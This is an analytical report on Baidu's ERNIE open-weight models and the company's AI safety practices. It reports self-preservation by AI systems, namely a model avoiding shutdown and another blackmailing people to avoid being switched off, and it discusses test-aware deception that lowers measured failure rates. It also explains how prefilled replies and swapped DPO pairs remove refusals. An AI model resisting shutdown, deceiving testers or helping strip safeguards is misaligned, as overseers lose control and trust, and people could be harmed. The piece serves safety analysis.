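Flash Base has the fewest safety defenses because Baidu released it without post-training. A base model has learned to continue text. Given the request "Write a letter threatening to burn down my neighbor's house", it might continue with more writing exercises, as if the request came from a list of them. But if a user types the first two lines of such a letter, the model may well write the rest. The user doesn't need a jailbreak, because nobody has trained the model to refuse.

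Flash Preview has had that later training and may refuse. People who run it themselves can get around a refusal in ways that a chatbot's users usually can't. They can write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "Here is the letter:", and let it continue, or they can train it further.

One method in Baidu's own post-training shows why refusals are reversible. The page for an earlier model, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, lists direct preference optimization (DPO) among the methods used for the 4.5 series. DPO learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, by minimizing

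$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here x is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\pi_{ref}$ is that probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the threatening letter, the model learns to refuse. Someone with the weights can swap the two answers and run the same procedure to teach the model to write the letter.

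Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because whoever downloads the model has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Filtering works better against misuse that requires rare technical knowledge than against misuse like writing threatening letters.

ERNIE 5.5 is hard to run because of its size. Its 280 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, 70 times as much as Vivo's phone model. For the slightly larger ERNIE 4.5 model, Baidu suggests 16 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 8 with more compression. Few people have that hardware at home, but companies and criminal groups can rent it.

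Baidu also cannot take back a published model. If it discovers a dangerous weakness in Flash Preview, it can release a better version, but existing copies will keep working. Similarly, Baidu can update its own chatbot's prepared replies to political questions, but it cannot change how a downloaded model answers them.

### What the licenses and model cards cover

Baidu released Flash Preview and the ERNIE 4.5 models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use, change and sell them. The license has no list of forbidden uses, so a person who used the models to commit a crime would be breaking the law without violating the license.

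The raw Flash Base has separate terms, as TechNode pointed out. They are set out in Baidu's own license, which the software directory TrustList lists as "ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0". ChinaTechNews called it an open-source license, which seems to be a mistake. Baidu was more permissive in 2025, when it published raw versions of ERNIE 4.5 under Apache 2.0, including the one described in Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*. A company can ban misuse in its own license, but it can enforce the ban only against people it can identify, and someone running a model in private is hard to identify.

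The model card (the page that describes a published model) for Baidu's large ERNIE 4.5 text model covers the model's design, its post-training methods and the commands for running it. It has no safety section or safety test results. The card's text says the model has had post-training, but the table below gives its training stage as "Pretraining". Developers need to know which is correct to judge whether the model is likely to refuse requests.

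The card also includes a prompt for answering questions using web pages. It has instructions to consider how recent and authoritative the pages are, but none to ignore commands hidden in them. Such an instruction would not stop every prompt injection, but developers copy prompt templates like this into their products, so it would have been a good place to mention the danger.

Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026) reproduces 13 of the 20 test results on Flash Preview's model card. The 13 cover programming, office work, tool use and reasoning, and none measures safety. The model scored 46.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of the four rival models in the table. This ability makes it useful in an agent like OpenClaw, where a bad decision can delete files. Whoever builds the agent has to supply the sandbox, the approvals and the filters.

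Chinese companies that offer a downloaded ERNIE model to the public still have to follow the Interim Measures, so they need to add filters. Baidu sells such filters, so it can give a model away and still earn money from the defenses that the download lacks.

### The case for publishing the weights

Baidu's argument for releasing Flash Base is mostly that other developers can skip the most expensive stage of training and researchers can compare training methods from what it calls "a clean research baseline". A hospital could also run a model on its own computers, so that patients' records never reach Baidu. In 2023 Baidu warned customers that the company running a model could study their data.

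Open weights would also help outsiders test ERNIE's defenses. Pan and Xu could measure how often ERNIE Bot refused political questions but not why. Researchers can now compare Flash Base, Flash Preview and the filtered version of Preview that Baidu offers through its cloud:

| Result for a question about the 1989 protests | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Flash Base does not know the main facts | The training data |
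| Flash Base knows them, but Flash Preview refuses to answer | Later training |
| Flash Preview answers at home but not through Baidu's cloud | Baidu's filters |

For this comparison, researchers would have to give a base model the beginning of a sentence and see how it continues, because base models do not reliably answer questions. They would also have to repeat each test, because a model's answers vary. But researchers who test downloaded models don't risk having their accounts suspended, as happened to those who tried jailbreaks on ERNIE Bot, and others can repeat the work on exactly the same weights years later.

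Having the weights makes these tests possible, but it also lets people remove the refusals. A historian might retrain Flash Preview to discuss the protests, and an arsonist might use the same method to get the threatening letter. Once both have the weights, Baidu cannot block only the harmful use.

How much a criminal gains from an open model depends on what else is available. Flash Preview came second among open models in a ranking of web programming, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), so withholding it would have denied criminals little they couldn't get elsewhere. That is a good argument for releasing any one model, but every developer can use it, and it weakens if a new model is clearly better than the others at something dangerous. Testing can show whether it is, but has to happen before release because Baidu cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

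## Who works on AI safety at Baidu, and which risks do they cover?

At least three groups at Baidu have a role in AI safety. Baidu Security sells filters, protects data and attacks Baidu's own models to find faults. The ERNIE team trains the models. A technology ethics committee, which Baidu set up in November 2023, oversees the company's AI principles. The groups' public documents cover leaked data, forbidden content and fraud at length, but contain much less on three dangers that many AI safety researchers worry about: models that can help with biological or cyber attacks, models that deceive the people testing them, and models that people can no longer control.

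### What became of AdvBox's people and ideas

Five X-Lab researchers wrote the 2020 AdvBox paper: Dou Goodman, Hao Xin, Wang Yang, Xiong Junfeng and Zhang Huan. Baidu's 2023 white paper on large models names no authors, so it doesn't show whether any of the five helped build the defenses around ERNIE. Tao Wei, who had led X-Lab, was listing Peking University as an address by 2020. The most likely link between X-Lab and the current work is Bao Chenfu, since someone of that name helped draft both official safety tests and the 2026 guide to AI agents. But Bao's team at X-Lab had studied phones, connected devices and Linux rather than image classifiers.

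The ideas are also hard to trace. In the AdvBox paper, Goodman and colleagues complained that neither cloud companies nor traditional security companies paid much attention to attacks on machine learning. Baidu is a cloud company that sells security, and its white paper three years later did not mention AdvBox. In the white paper, Baidu does warn that someone could use adversarial examples to make a model produce false information, then spread it on social media and disturb public order. X-Lab had used adversarial examples to hide a man from a camera, but Baidu now treats them mostly as a content problem.

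The white paper's bibliography lists seven research papers, all about computing with private or encrypted data, which suggests that the white paper focused on that instead.

Like X-Lab's researchers before it, Baidu's blue team attacks systems to improve defense. Baidu calls this 以攻促防 ("using attack to improve defense") and says it borrowed the idea from internet security exercises. X-Lab's researchers named other companies' services as their targets, while the blue team tests Baidu's own models. Attacking one's own system is common practice in the security industry, so Baidu would probably have done it without AdvBox.

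Baidu also seems to publish less about its security testing than it once did. X-Lab published its code and reported how often each attack worked against each service, while Baidu's white paper gives no success rates for the blue team's prompts. The white paper is a sales document, so less detail is expected than in a research paper, but outsiders still learned more about Amazon's image classifier from X-Lab than they have about ERNIE from the blue team.

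### Running a model where nobody can look

Baidu describes MesaTEE, its system for running models in protected hardware, in more technical detail than any of its content filters. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model further on patient records, using Baidu's computers, without letting Baidu's staff read the records. With MesaTEE, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets up a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and blocks everything outside it, including the software that manages it, from reading its memory.
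2. As the virtual machine starts, the system records a digital fingerprint of the software that loads. It also checks the signature on each software package before running it.
3. The hospital requests the fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects. If someone has changed the software, the two differ and the hospital sends nothing. This check is called remote attestation.
4. The hospital sends the records in encrypted form. Only the virtual machine can read them, and it encrypts them again before writing anything to disk.

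Program files are not secret, but nobody should be able to alter them. MesaTEE protects them with a hash tree, in which each fingerprint covers the ones below it and the top one covers everything. If each fingerprint covers two others, 20 levels of branching are enough for about a million blocks of data ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$), and the system can check one block in about 20 steps without reading the rest.

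MesaTEE runs on processors from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Hygon. Baidu says models run about as fast with its protection as without it, but gives no measurements.

None of this changes what a model writes. A model that would write a letter threatening to burn down a neighbor's house would still write it inside the protected machine, where Baidu's staff would be less able to notice. Any prompt filter would also have to run inside the machine.

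Protected hardware could still help with more serious dangers, such as the theft of a model that could help someone make a weapon. A system like MesaTEE makes a model's weights harder to steal, but it can't protect ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, because anyone can download that model.

### "Safety and controllability"

Baidu was discussing the safety and control of AI years before it had a chatbot. In May 2018 its chief executive, Robin Li, presented four principles for AI, the highest being that it should be safe and controllable. The others are equal access to technology, empowering people, and bringing them more freedom. Later that year, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an international group concerned with the responsible use of AI, and spoke of the need to ensure the technology's "safety and controllability". The company included Li's principles in its sustainability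 report for 2020. By empowerment, Li meant helping people learn and grow "rather than surpassing and replacing humans", according to a 2025 case study by EOS, a service of the investment manager Hermes that presses companies on behalf of investors.

That purpose is clear, but it includes no instructions for engineers whose model does surpass people at something dangerous. "Controllability" is also ambiguous, because the usual Chinese phrase, 安全可控, can mean that a machine obeys its operator or that a buyer doesn't depend on a supplier. The government research institute CAICT, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), applies the phrase to banks that run purchased AI on their own computers.

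EOS had been asking Baidu for AI principles since 2019. Replying to a letter in 2020, Baidu described how it blocked harmful content, trained customers, collected user feedback and reduced bias. It published fuller rules, the "Baidu AI Ethics Measures", in August 2024. EOS welcomed them but suggested that Baidu add "no-go" areas, or uses of AI with unacceptable risk, which implies that the rules had no such list at the time. EOS publishes these case studies to show that its work gets results, so it had little reason to exaggerate what was missing.

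A no-go list would matter because a company's principles can conflict with its launch dates. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has a stronger case if the company has already written down what "too dangerous" means.

### What Baidu has promised

In December 2024, Baidu was among the first 17 companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety and security, set up specialized teams, and have experts attack each model before releasing or updating it. They also promised to take "appropriate" safety measures when they open-source models.

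The commitments mention loss of control in one phrase, "uncontrollable elements." Signatories promise to assess risks in new applications, including such elements in agents and robots, and to share their findings with the public, but they don't promise to hold back a model if the findings are bad.

Much of the wording is loose. Each company sets its own "realistic" limits on risk and can inform the public through model documentation, service agreements "or others". The model card for Baidu's large ERNIE 4.5 text model has no safety section, but under this wording that is not necessarily a breach.

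CAICT, which drafted the commitments, reported in January 2026 that 22 companies had signed. By July 2025, 18 companies had published examples of their practices, such as how they organized their safety teams and tested their models. CAICT counts 43 examples, an average of about 2.4 per company, while there are six commitments. It doesn't name the 18 companies, so its account doesn't show whether Baidu was one of them. CAICT also mentions outside testing as a future way to verify companies' disclosures.

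A revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, came out the same month. The security news site Secrss (2025) reproduced it without a list of signatories. The revision adds a promise to study how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which could cover biological weapons, although the text doesn't name them. It also drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents, which makes it less explicit about dangers from the models themselves.

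The international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are stricter. Companies that signed them must define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risk below that level (MLex, 2025). In January 2025, Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models that had signed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). More Chinese companies had joined by February, so Baidu could have signed after January.

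Baidu's newest promise is a privacy pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu was among the first 31 companies to sign it, in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Such rules would not prevent an agent from paying a false invoice or ignoring an order to stop.

### What the ERNIE team reports

The people who train ERNIE write mostly about how it works and how well it performs. The ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) has eight sections, none of them about safety. In the section on training data, the team mentions filters that remove "low-quality and unsafe content" but doesn't define "unsafe". In the section on post-training, "safe" describes a strategy so cautious that the model stops improving.

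The team compared the finished model with its competitors on 21 text tests. Six measured its skill as an agent, for example at using tools and browsing the web, and none measured whether it refused harmful requests. A safety result does appear among the voice tests. It comes from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the score is apparently the percentage that the model refused:

| Model | AdvBench score in the voice test |
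|---|---|
| Kimi Audio | 100.00 |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.30 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 99.23 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 99.23 |
| ERNIE 5.0 before post-training | 98.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.46 |

If the team used all 520 requests in AdvBench, ERNIE 5.0 failed to refuse four. Every model in the table did about as well, so the test is too easy to show which one is safer. The raw model's result is odd because developers normally teach refusals during post-training. It may have learned to refuse from examples in its training data, or the scoring may count a useless reply as a refusal. The requests in AdvBench are also blunt, so a high score doesn't show how ERNIE would respond to someone who disguised a request for burglary instructions as a request for a scene from a novel.

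Other results in the report are a reason to look further. ERNIE 5.0 scored 86.36% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. An exam can't show whether a model could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, since much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that goes wrong in ways no textbook describes. To find out, a developer needs biologists who know which answers would help. A filter trained to recognize pornography and forbidden politics can't replace them, because a dangerous biology question can look much like a student's homework.

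Cyberattacks are closer to Baidu Security's expertise. Its white paper lists them among the ways people might misuse a model. The hard part of testing ERNIE for this risk is judging whether an attack program it writes works, and the blue team could do that. A company can run such a test without mentioning it in a technical report about the model's design.

### When the model itself is the suspect

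In X-Lab's work, the attacker was a person who altered a picture, while the white paper covers thieves, fraudsters, competitors and malicious users. Baidu's sandbox, for instance, is meant to stop people from stealing the data or the model. Researchers who study loss of control also ask what happens if the model itself works against the people in charge of it.

CAICT takes this possibility seriously. It describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a staged scenario in which people were about to switch it off. Neither example involves ERNIE. CAICT thanks Baidu and eleven other organizations for their help with the report but doesn't mention which parts they helped with.

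Deception is a particular problem for testers. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 5% of its real jobs, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would measure a failure rate of

$$0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The automated system in Baidu's white paper would have this weakness, because it judges what a model answers and assumes that the model would answer a real user the same way.

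CAICT describes several ways around the problem. Testers can mislead the model about whether it is being trained, tested or used, disguise a test as a routine job, or check the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. CAICT's examples come from organizations outside China, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. This suggests that Chinese companies had published little such work by early 2026, but a short list of examples is weak evidence about any one company.

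Baidu Security has relevant experience in risk control, which depends on comparing behavior over time instead of trusting a single check, because a fraudster with a thousand fake accounts also behaves well while someone is watching. The AIIA guide that Baidu helped draft recommends limiting what agents can access and having a person who can stop them. Those measures work whether an agent has misunderstood its instructions, been tricked or started pursuing its own aim.

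### Does anyone own these risks?

The table compares Baidu's 2023 white paper with the commitments it signed in 2024. The last column is a judgment about which of Baidu Security's skills would be useful:

| Danger | In the white paper? | In the 2024 commitments? | Useful skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes, as misuse | Not by name | Finding flaws and testing attack programs |
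| Help with biological weapons | No | Not by name | Filtering prompts, but only with biologists' help |
| Deceiving testers | No | Not by name | Detecting suspects who change their behavior |
| Loss of human control | No | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents | Sandboxes, limited access, emergency shutdown |

The gaps may mean that nobody at Baidu is responsible for these dangers. A security organization naturally works on the attacks it sees every day, such as the thousands of fake accounts, and nobody has yet lost control of ERNIE. CAICT points out that the chance of someone using AI to make biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, which makes it hard to argue for a budget. It also writes that large companies usually give AI safety to one department, which struggles to coordinate all the others. CAICT wasn't writing about Baidu in particular, but Baidu is the kind of company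 it describes.

The other possibility is that people at Baidu do this work and don't publish it. Baidu certainly filters content, and it publishes no error rates for that either, so its silence about biology means less than the same silence would from a more open company. Suppose the chance that Baidu has a private program on biological risks is 50%, and that it would keep such a program quiet nine times out of ten. Taking the silence into account lowers the chance only slightly:

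$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

But in December 2024, Baidu promised to share its safety research with the public. If that promise makes Baidu only 50% likely to keep quiet about a program it has, the estimated probability that one exists falls to 33%. These inputs are guesses, but Baidu's silence should be stronger evidence against a program after the promise than before it.

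Regulation also leads Baidu to focus on other risks. According to Concordia AI, Chinese providers have to register public chatbots, and the process includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The authorities registered 238 systems in 2024. A chatbot that fails on political content can't launch, so companies have an immediate reason to work on that first. Concordia AI also found at least three government-backed institutes publishing tests for frontier risks, so Baidu may expect others to do part of the work on those risks.

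These explanations are compatible. Baidu could have skilled people and some unpublished tests, but no one with the authority to stop a launch. The commitments require a leader responsible for AI safety and security, but don't specify what that person may veto. Before Baidu published the ERNIE 5.5 weights, somebody should have asked whether the model could give too much information about making weapons. The security staff, the ERNIE team and the ethics committee could each have assumed that one of the others had asked.
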